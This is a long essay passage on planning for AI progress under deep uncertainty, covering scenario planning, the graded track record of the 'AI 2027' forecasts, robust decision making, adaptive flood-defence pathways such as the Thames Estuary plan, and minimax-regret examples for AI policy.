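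Farmer and Lafond's formula also suggests how far ahead to forecast. The two terms in its brackets, *τ* and *τ*²/*m*, are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the true trend contributes more to the error than future shocks combined. AI's faster pace began in about 2024, so a forecast that continues it much past 2029 depends mainly on the assumed slope.

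## How do scenarios help when the mechanism of change is unknown?

Scenario planners write several coherent accounts of how the future might go and ask how a decision would turn out in each. They don't need to know which account is right, or even what would cause it. Unlike forecasters who extend a trend, they don't assume that past growth is a guide to future growth. Some writers on AI have also used scenarios as forecasts, with dates and numbers that others can check.

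### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, who later helped to write the 1967 list of a hundred innovations, developed the method at RAND in the 1950s. He wanted military planners to think through how a nuclear war might begin, spread and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so he had no past cases to count. He wrote out imaginary sequences of events, or "scenarios", a word from the film business, in which each step followed plausibly from the one before. He looked for points at which a different decision would have changed the outcome.

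Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, adapted scenario planning for business in the early 1970s. His team's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as faster or slower economic growth, and managers could do little with them. Wack then tried to separate developments that were still uncertain from those that were already settled but not yet visible. He compared the settled ones to a flood on the lower Ganges, which anyone who knows the river can predict a few days ahead from heavy monsoon rain upstream.

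Something similar was happening in the oil market. Demand was rising fast, and some of the main exporting countries were earning more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack's team urged Shell's managers to prepare for a sharp price rise, although the team couldn't know what would trigger it. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and by early 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled.

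This episode made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works. It concerns one company and one crisis, and much of the account comes from the planners themselves. Companies whose scenarios missed a crisis have had little reason to publicise them.

### Four futures for AI

Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, popularised a standard procedure in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Planners start from a decision they have to make and list the forces that could affect its outcome. They rank these forces by importance and uncertainty. They include the predictable forces in every scenario and use the most important uncertain ones as the axes along which the scenarios differ. They then write the scenarios, work out what each would mean for the decision, and choose signs that would show which scenario is unfolding.

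Imagine that a government's AI safety institute has to plan its spending for the next five years. It could hire specialists in today's language models, buy computing power for large tests, or keep some money in reserve. Data centres that are nearly finished will probably open whatever happens, so they belong in every scenario. But the institute doesn't know whether current methods are enough to produce AI that can carry out a year-long research project unaided. It also doesn't know whether the next large gain will come gradually or abruptly, say with three years' worth of ordinary progress arriving in six months. Combining the two questions gives four futures:

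| Current methods | Next large gain | What people would see | What it means for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffice | Gradual | Familiar systems handle slightly longer projects every few months | It can keep extending its present tests |
| Suffice | Abrupt | One company's familiar systems go from week-long to months-long projects in half a year | Its tests still work but are suddenly too easy, so it needs spare staff and early access |
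| Fall short | Gradual | Progress slows, and unfamiliar systems take over one use at a time | It has time to retrain its specialists |
| Fall short | Abrupt | After a slow period, an unfamiliar system overtakes all the others within months | Its tests and specialists may be out of date just when it needs them most |

None of these descriptions names an architecture. The planners could fill in the last one by deciding how much computing power the new system needs, how many organisations could copy it, and which existing safety techniques still work on it. They might suppose that a little-known company trains the system for a tenth of the usual cost, and that the system doesn't write out its reasoning in words inspectors can read. A recurrent network, a diffusion model or a design nobody has described could fit that description.

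The institute would respond in much the same way in each case. It would want some staff who can study unfamiliar systems quickly, and some tests that measure what a system does without relying on how it works inside. An expert who cannot say whether the probability of "something nobody has thought of yet" is 10% or 60% can still help to plan for it.

This approach covers only the effects that somebody thinks of. A new method might matter mainly through something missing from the planners' list, such as a need for a scarce material. The table can also mislead people into treating the four futures as equally likely, though nothing in the procedure supports that. The axes may not be independent. For example, if AI systems take over most AI research, they might both speed up progress and find a replacement for current methods.

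### A story that mostly held up

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote his best guess for the first year, treated it as fact when guessing the next year, and so on. He expected developers to turn text predictors into chatbots, then let them write "notes to self" before answering, and then combine them into groups of agents that check each other's work.

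*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The fully right share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. These results are encouraging but rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo.

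Kokotajlo correctly predicted that capable agents would appear in 2025, but he was wrong about how developers would train them. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he had expected developers to train language models on games such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Developers instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A company that had used his scenario to prepare for agents would have been ready on time, but it would have wasted any money it invested in game-playing AI.

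Other dates were further off. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted this for mid-2024. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but most were late.

### AI 2027 and its graders

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as its AI systems take over its programming and then its research. By the end of 2027, the systems far exceed human abilities. The scenario includes many dated numbers so that readers can check it as time passes.

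In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. An event the scenario places 20 months after publication would come after about 31 months at the lower pace and 27 at the higher. The scenario has AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it to take somewhat longer because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

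The 65% is an average of very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion four months later than a leading company reached that value in the scenario.

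The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions so that topics with many predictions would not dominate, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The original graph of time horizons also contained a mistake, so progress was at 66% of the pace it showed but 104% of the pace the underlying model implied.

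Grades of the scenario's 2025 predictions also provide little evidence about its most contentious part. The early chapters mostly extend trends that were already visible, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up AI research. A reader could accept that the scenario was nearly right about revenue and programming in 2025 and still doubt that superintelligence will follow within a year of automated programming.

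FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, expected AI to outperform the best human programmers in 2032, later than the scenario did. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds many parallels between the scenario and the events of the following year. In the scenario, a fictional company trains a model to write code and browse the web, which also makes it a good hacker, and later keeps a powerful model secret. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws as a side effect of better coding and reasoning, and it restricted the model to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch moved its date only one year earlier, to 2031.

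Some of the parallels are loose. In the scenario's May 2027 chapter, OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on the use of its models. A judge later blocked that decision. A strict grader could call the prediction wrong, because the government acted against a whole company, not individual employees. A story with hundreds of details gives readers many chances to find a resemblance, and FutureSearch says it can't measure how many of the details were right.

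*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a later scenario by the same team, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). It should be judged by whether its steps would work and whether governments could take them, even if the outcome seems unlikely.

### Types of expert and what they imply

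Sarma and colleagues use scenarios in a less narrative way. They trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether current methods are enough, how fast AI research will accelerate once AI can do much of it, and how fast the economy will change as a result. They then describe typical combinations of answers and what each would imply for policy:

| Type of expert | Expected timing | What it implies |
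|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid social change |
| Paradigm shift advocate, moderate | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern today's narrower systems and fund a variety of approaches |
| Economic sceptic | Large economic effects in the 2040s or later, perhaps long after AGI | Treat capability and impact separately and adjust labour policy as effects appear |

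A minister can use the types to test a policy without deciding which experts to believe. A permanent team that tests new AI systems would be useful under all four views. Paying now to retrain millions of office workers makes sense mainly if the scaling maximalists are right and the economic sceptics are wrong. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

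However, these types leave out a long plateau followed by a new method that spreads within months, which is the fourth future in the safety institute's plan. The moderate paradigm shift advocates expect abilities to rise gradually, and the sceptical ones think it is too early to ask about the speed. Planners who used the types as their scenarios would miss the case in which their tools fail most suddenly. Sarma and colleagues also mention a long stagnation, caused for example by a shortage of credit or a public backlash, but do not develop it.

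### Forecasts under stated conditions

Scenarios can also separate two questions that economic forecasters usually answer together: what AI will be able to do and how much difference that will make. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

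Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance programmer and can compress years of scientific research into months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a human, but companies don't need to have adopted it. None of the definitions mentions how the AI works, so an economist can judge how likely each scenario is without having a view on transformers.

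The participants forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then for each scenario. They also estimated the probability of each scenario. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61%, yet the median overall forecast was for growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official forecasts. If progress was rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5% and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

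To see how the design separates the sources of disagreement, suppose there are only two scenarios, rapid and ordinary. One economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The overall forecast is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.2%

Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and expects economic growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her forecast is 2.2%. A colleague who agrees about the effects of rapid progress but gives it a 40% chance will forecast 2.4%. A third economist who accepts the 20% chance but expects rapid progress to bring growth of 10% will forecast 3.6%. In this example, disagreement about AI's effects changes the forecast much more than disagreement about its pace.

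Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in the real answers. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views about the effects of very capable AI, and a smaller part came from different expectations about the pace of AI progress. On this evidence, a perfect forecast of AI's abilities in 2030 would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

The wording of the scenarios may exaggerate this result. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely meets the description and another may imagine AI far beyond it. The scenarios also stop at 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050, so two economists who accept the same abilities in 2030 may expect very different ones by 2050. The analysis would count both kinds of disagreement as being about economic effects, even though they are partly about AI.

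### Convincing, detailed and less likely

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, because every detail is another thing that has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but that writing one can reveal gaps in an argument and raise questions he would not otherwise have asked.

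Readers often find a more detailed story more believable, even though adding details can't make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since it requires an extra event, but the average estimate for it was about three times as high.

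Tetlock tested whether working through scenarios had a similar effect on the political experts whose forecasts he had been collecting. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which they considered whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into more specific paths involving elections, a referendum in Quebec and the state of the economy, and the experts' probabilities for these paths added up to 1.58 on average.

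The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, tended to dismiss strange possibilities and so avoided some of the error. *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, adds that foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors.

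Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% did not restore the lost accuracy. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. After the exercise, the various paths to a break-up add up to 90% and the paths to survival to 110%. Dividing both by two gives 45% and 55%, which more than doubles the expert's original probability of a break-up. Because Canada stayed together, the expert's Brier score on that question would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.20. After this correction, the foxes were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs.

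The loss of accuracy is less conclusive than the faulty arithmetic, because probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens. Tetlock used only two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy, so different events in one country could have changed the accuracy result. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who raised the chance of a break-up was perhaps not so foolish.

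Forecasters can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. A forecaster may start by giving the transformer a 20% chance of being replaced within five years. After reading vivid accounts of how the replacement could come from a university, a Chinese company or AI researchers, the forecaster might give each route 15%. If the routes don't overlap, the total is now 45%, although none of the accounts contained new evidence.

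### Shared blind spots

A set of scenarios can also be too narrow if their writers share interests and assumptions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that both of Kokotajlo's stories predicted technology well but mostly failed on politics, geopolitics and culture. *What 2026 Looks Like* had AI propaganda spreading widely and the internet splitting into separate worlds for different political groups. In *AI 2027*, China unites its AI companies in one national effort by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

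Nardo thinks politics is harder to predict because it has no equivalent of the steady trend in computing power. The authors' backgrounds may also have played a part, since people who know AI research well can imagine its next steps in detail but may rely on simpler ideas about how governments behave. Either way, more scenarios by the same people won't help much. A team could instead ask a diplomat or a trade union official to write one, and check whether it depends on anything the other scenarios leave out.

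### Do scenario exercises improve judgment?

Supporters of scenario planning argue that people are usually too sure of their forecasts, so it helps to make more futures seem possible. Paul Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). He had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they built scenarios, and the ranges generally became wider. Schoemaker's explanation is that one bias offsets another, because vivid stories make unusual outcomes seem more likely and people otherwise tend to ignore them.

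Working through scenarios helps forecasters whose ranges are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 expected AI to have a time horizon of 5 to 10 hours by November 2026. After working through a scenario in which a new training method speeds up progress, the forecaster might widen the range to 3 to 40 hours, which would have included the actual result of 27 hours. But if the forecaster's ranges were already wide enough, widening them would only have made them less informative.

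Later studies gave mixed results. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that people who read scenarios with conflicting outcomes gave wider ranges, but that reading scenarios also made people more confident in their forecasts. In an experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), management students who went through a scenario exercise were less influenced by how a choice was worded and did better on the study's measure of decision quality.

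Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked freight transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts did not become more or less confident overall. They came to favour an investment if it did well in the scenario they had just considered and to doubt it if it did badly. They also moved towards more flexible options, which is useful under deep uncertainty. But because the choice of scenarios affected their views, whoever writes the scenarios can influence the decision, deliberately or not.

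These studies are moderate evidence that scenarios change how people think, and weak evidence that they lead to better results. Most of the experiments used students and short exercises, and measured the width of a range or the quality of a choice on paper. It is very hard to tell whether scenarios help organisations over ten or twenty years, because well-run organisations may be more likely to use them.

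Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings are compatible, because in both, imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. This helps when people give a range for one quantity, but harms their estimates when they assign a separate probability to each of many branches. A planning team can therefore record its probabilities before the exercise and use the scenarios afterwards to test its plans. If someone then wants to raise a probability, the team can ask what new evidence they found in the scenario.

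People can also learn to avoid the faulty arithmetic. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his collaborators gave some participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the programme a rare case of training helping people overcome their biases. The scenario course taught participants to examine their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%.

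## How can a decision be made when no forecast can be trusted?

One policy may work best if AI progress stalls and another if it speeds up, but a government still has to choose between them. The usual approach is to give each future a probability and pick the policy with the best average result. When people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them, analysts can look for a policy that does fairly well in most of the futures they can imagine, and decide in advance what would make them change it.

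### Testing a plan until it fails

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making (RDM) at RAND, where analysts had long argued about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming battle. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left time for analysis. The modellers declined, saying their models existed to provide insight. The sceptics doubted that anyone could gain insight from a model whose predictions they didn't trust. Supporters of RDM reply that such a model can still help people find a plan's weaknesses. A naval planner could have used one to examine how each possible fleet would fare if Argentina's anti-ship missiles worked better than expected, which they did.

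David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of the method to study climate policy. They began with four policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together, and neither. They listed 30 things they did not know, such as how fast cleaner technologies would get cheaper, how readily companies would learn from one another, and how much damage climate change would do. They used a simulation to estimate how the policies and the unknowns would affect economic output and emissions.

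Robalino and Lempert then generated 1,611 futures, each with different values for the 30 unknowns. Every future had to be consistent with the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, yet mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. They ran the policies through every future and recorded each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future.

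Next, they looked for the conditions that the bad futures had in common. The tax alone did best if companies adopted new technology easily or climate damage was low. Otherwise the combination did best, and even where it came second, its regret was fairly small. Newer studies use an algorithm to find such conditions, searching for a few simple ones that cover most of a policy's failures and few of its successes.

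Analysts use these conditions to revise the policy, then test it again. Robalino and Lempert had designed their subsidy from the start to end once the technology reached a certain market share, or if it missed a minimum share by a deadline. As a final check, they had a program search for a future that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

The same steps can expose a weakness in an AI rule. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, although regulators can also designate models on other grounds. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today will need only 1/27 as much, and the presumption will no longer cover it. A new method that cut the requirement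 to 1/30 would have that effect at once. The threshold fails in futures where computing power is no longer a good guide to ability, so an obvious revision is to add a test of ability.

### A flood plan with movable deadlines

RDM helps planners find out when a policy would fail, but they also need to know what to do next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan a sequence of policies. Planners first define success in measurable terms, such as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. For each possible action, they estimate its tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting the target. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", and it differs between scenarios. A rough estimate of this date is enough, such as about 50 years from now, with a range of 40 to 60.

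Planners then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can change to another action before the current one stops working. They choose a route for now, keep open the later routes they may need, and decide what to monitor. A signpost is what they monitor, such as sea level, and a trigger is the value at which they act.

Some actions rule out later ones. In a simplified study of the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing arrangements for fresh water would last about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add ten. After that, the Dutch government could raise the level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake, to store more water. But if it had already dealt with flooding by installing huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level, it would have ruled that option out.

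The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from tidal floods uses this approach. Its best-known defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against very high tides. When the barrier opened in 1984, its planners expected it to last until 2030, but the Environment Agency, which runs it, later extended that to 2070. Every five years, officials check signposts such as the rate of sea level rise, the number of homes and the condition of the defences, and every ten years they update the plan, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

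Another signpost is how often the barrier closes. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures prevent engineers from maintaining the gates properly, which makes the gates less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let London tolerate higher tides, so the barrier could stay open more often.

Nobody in 2012 needed to predict the right dates for the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, because the Environment Agency could revise them later. The first full review found that sea level rise had accelerated and that the defences were deteriorating faster. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency therefore moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. It also kept every replacement option open, because a new analysis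 had found that their costs and benefits were closer than it had thought.

But the deadlines may still be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the cost at £20 billion or more. The plan allows thirty years between choosing a replacement in 2040 and having it ready in 2070. On the same schedule, a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. Engineers may be able to build faster, but even a well-monitored plan for a slow problem can run short of time.

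### Three policies and three futures

A hypothetical government has to choose an AI policy without a reliable forecast. It is considering three futures: current methods soon produce AI that can do most office work, a new method suddenly arrives and does the same, or progress stalls for many years. It can wait, prepare in stages, or start a full programme built for today's systems. Staged preparation means hiring a small expert team, drafting emergency powers, and spending more only when signposts show that it is needed.

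The table gives each policy's total cost in billions of dollars, including any damage from being unprepared. The regret, in brackets, is the cost minus the lowest cost in the same column:

| Policy | Current methods suffice soon | New method arrives abruptly | Long stall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (80) | 120 (70) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 40 (20) | 50 (0) | 15 (15) | 20 |
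| Full programme | 20 (0) | 60 (10) | 60 (60) | 60 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The rule requires no probabilities. Here that policy is staged preparation, which is the best policy in only one of the three futures but is never far from the best.

Someone who prefers to use probabilities may reach the same answer without knowing them precisely. Let *s* be the probability of a long stall, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The average costs are

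Wait: 110 × (1 − *s*)

Staged preparation: 45 × (1 − *s*) + 15*s* = 45 − 30*s*

Full programme: 40 × (1 − *s*) + 60*s* = 40 + 20*s*

Staged preparation costs less than the full programme when 45 − 30*s* is below 40 + 20*s*, which means *s* is above 10%. It costs less than waiting when 45 − 30*s* is below 110 − 110*s*, which means *s* is below about 81%. If a minister's advisers put the chance of a stall at 15%, 40% and 75%, staged preparation costs the least under all three estimates, so the minister can choose it without deciding which adviser is right.

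The assumption that the first two futures are equally likely matters only near the ends of this range. If the stall's probability is between 31% and 80%, staged preparation is cheapest however the remaining probability is divided. As the stall's probability falls below 10%, a wrong choice costs little at first. At 5%, the full programme saves an average of only $2.5 billion.

More precise forecasts of the stall would help little here unless they put the probability outside the range. The government would do better to check the costs, especially whether staged preparation would cost only 50 if a new method arrived abruptly. The example works because one policy is tolerable in every future, but in some real decisions no such policy exists.

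### Matching the response to the evidence

Sarma and colleagues recommend something like staged preparation for AI. They list investments that would be useful on any timeline, including technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. They expect these to stay useful after a paradigm change because none of them depends on a particular architecture.

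For other policies, they suggest acting on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, since a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Officials would need to test such models before release. Support for research should continue steadily, because laboratories and training programmes take years to build. Help for workers can wait for measurable changes in wages and employment, but the means of providing it should be ready beforehand, because a government that starts designing better unemployment insurance after millions have lost their jobs will be years late.

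Sarma and colleagues also warn against preparing for the shortest timelines without weighing the drawbacks. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research, and people rarely notice inventions that nobody pursued. The threat of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any spending. The $60 billion cost of the full programme in a long stall represents this kind of loss.

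They propose two triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, which AI would reach in less than six months if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in about eleven months if it returned to doubling every seven. The second trigger is much harder to apply because, although companies can count how much of their code AI writes, there is no agreed way to measure the share of research it does.

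Researchers disagree about whether to decide in advance how to respond when AI reaches a trigger. Under *responsible scaling policies*, AI companies promise stronger precautions once their models reach certain abilities. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that these policies control one company's decisions fairly well but cope poorly with outside shocks, because they lack external signposts, triggers that work across different fields, and responses that the parties have committed to in advance. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think the right response depends too much on circumstances to be settled beforehand.

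A government could commit to the procedure and leave the response open. For instance, when a trigger is reached, a named committee would have to meet within two weeks and publish a decision, even if it decides to do nothing. This would make the trigger harder to ignore, and the committee could still consider facts nobody had foreseen.

### Rules about what a system can do

A rule based on what AI systems can do can still apply when the way they are built changes. If a law requires extra security for any AI system that can break into a well-defended computer network unaided, it applies equally to a transformer, a diffusion model and a design nobody has described yet. A law about "large language models" might exempt a new kind of system that needed the extra security.

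The ability is hard to measure. Regulators can check a computing threshold before training starts, but they can test what a model does only once it exists and only with the developer's cooperation. Tests also become less reliable if their questions end up in training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU exam questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. A new kind of system might also do badly on tests designed for its predecessors and still be dangerous. For example, a system that plans by simulating the physical world could fail a written chemistry exam but be good at running a laboratory.

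Regulators can combine the two kinds of rule. Computing power can determine which developers must submit their models for testing, and the test results can determine which precautions apply. To cover new methods that need less computing power, the law could also require every developer to report any model that scores above a certain level on a security test.

### Signs of a new method

Signposts for a new paradigm differ in how early they appear and in who can see them:

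| Signpost | Who could see it first | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new design's advantage grows with scale | The laboratory testing it, and others if it publishes | The advantage may disappear in larger tests |
| A company moves most of its experiments to one unfamiliar method | Its own staff | The company may be wrong |
| Several leading researchers move to the same new project | Anyone | People change jobs for many reasons |
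| Developers of open models adopt a new component | Anyone who reads the published designs | It may only save money |
| A model matches its rivals with far less computing power | Its developer | It may have learned from a rival's answers |
| Scores jump on a test that developers have not seen | Outside testers with access | The test may be small |

The earliest signs of a new paradigm are mostly inside the laboratories. The transformer was an exception, because its inventors published the design. Before reasoning models were released, outsiders had a hint that something was coming but no way to tell whether it would work. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a breakthrough. OpenAI released o1 ten months later.

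Open models give the clearest public warning of new methods. Kimi Linear, for example, let outsiders study most of Kimi K3's components in advance. If the next important method comes from a company that keeps its designs secret, outsiders may learn of it only from a product's price or abilities.

Early signs also produce many false alarms. Suppose 40 new designs a year beat the transformer in small tests, but only one every five years replaces the leading method. Someone who reacted to every result would raise about 200 alarms for each real change. The response to an early sign should therefore be cheap, such as paying a university to repeat the test with a model ten times larger. If the advantage grows, the government can start adapting its safety tests and save expensive measures for systems that show dangerous abilities.

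Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid progress, and they want laboratories to measure it in a standard way. A company may not want to be the only one publishing these figures, since they could help competitors or attract regulators. Governments or industry groups may therefore have to arrange the sharing. The figures would help people judge how fast methods might change but not which method would come next, because a laboratory could automate most of its research and still work only on improving transformers.

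### Probabilities by the back door

Bayesians, who think a rational person should express every uncertainty as a probability, object that these methods use probabilities implicitly. When analysts leave out futures they consider implausible, they in effect give them a probability near zero. Robalino and Lempert, for example, assumed that no new energy technology would spread faster than the fastest on record. A similar limit in a study of AI could exclude the futures in which preparation matters most.

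Counting futures also introduces probabilities. Suppose the government in the invented example picks the policy that keeps regret at 10 or below in the most futures. The full programme meets that limit in two of the three futures, and each of the other policies meets it in one. An analyst then divides the long stall into three futures with the same costs, caused by a shortage of electricity, by regulation and by technical limits. Waiting then meets the limit in three of the five futures, the full programme in two and staged preparation in one. The government's choice switches to waiting because the stall is now counted three times, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the world.

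Minimax regret avoids this problem because dividing a future into identical parts doesn't change a policy's largest regret. But it can be far too cautious. If there were a 99% chance of a stall, waiting would cost $1.1 billion on average and staged preparation $15.3 billion, yet someone following the rule would still choose staged preparation.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the rule's answer, as the statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954. Suppose the government could buy large stakes in today's AI companies. It would make $50 billion if current methods soon sufficed, but lose $150 billion if a new method arrived abruptly and $100 billion in a long stall. The largest regret from buying the stakes is $100 billion, so the rule rejects them. But they change the best result in the first future from a cost of $20 billion to a profit of $50 billion, which adds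 $70 billion to every other policy's regret there. The largest regret becomes $90 billion for staged preparation and $70 billion for the full programme, so the government would switch to the full programme because of an investment it doesn't intend to make.

Users of RDM can answer that they don't rely on a single rule. Staged preparation still has the lowest worst-case cost, at 50. It also still has the lowest average cost if the first two futures are equally likely and the stall's probability is between 10% and 81%. When one rule gives a different result from the others, analysts can find out why before deciding.

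Analysts can also bring in probabilities explicitly at the end. Robalino and Lempert plotted which policy was better for each combination of the probability of high climate damage and the probability of serious obstacles to new technology. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart. A Bayesian could reasonably call this a sensitivity analysis and accept it. The practical difference is that the analysts work out which probabilities affect the choice before asking people to argue about them.

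This doesn't always settle which policy to choose. If the government's advisers put the chance of a stall anywhere from 5% to 95%, each of the three policies is best at some probability in that range. The government then has to decide whether it cares more about the average cost or about avoiding the worst outcome.

### Acting on a warning in time

An adaptive plan works only if people have time to respond after a trigger. Suppose an agency takes 18 months to hire staff and build new tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times while it prepares, a 32-fold increase. To be ready for AI that can complete two-week (80-hour) projects, the agency would have to start when the horizon was 2.5 hours, a level AI passed in about autumn 2025. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, the agency would have to start at about 13 hours, a level AI has also passed.

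Public bodies may find it hard to move faster. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that to adopt AI, an organisation has to change its routines, structure, data practices and culture as well as buy software. The paper recommends adaptive management partly for this reason, but slow organisations are less able to carry it out.

One answer is to do the slow work before the warning. A government can pass emergency powers, sign contracts with testing companies and train reserve staff while it is still unsure whether it will need them. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, an agency that could respond in two months could wait until the horizon reached about 54 hours before acting.

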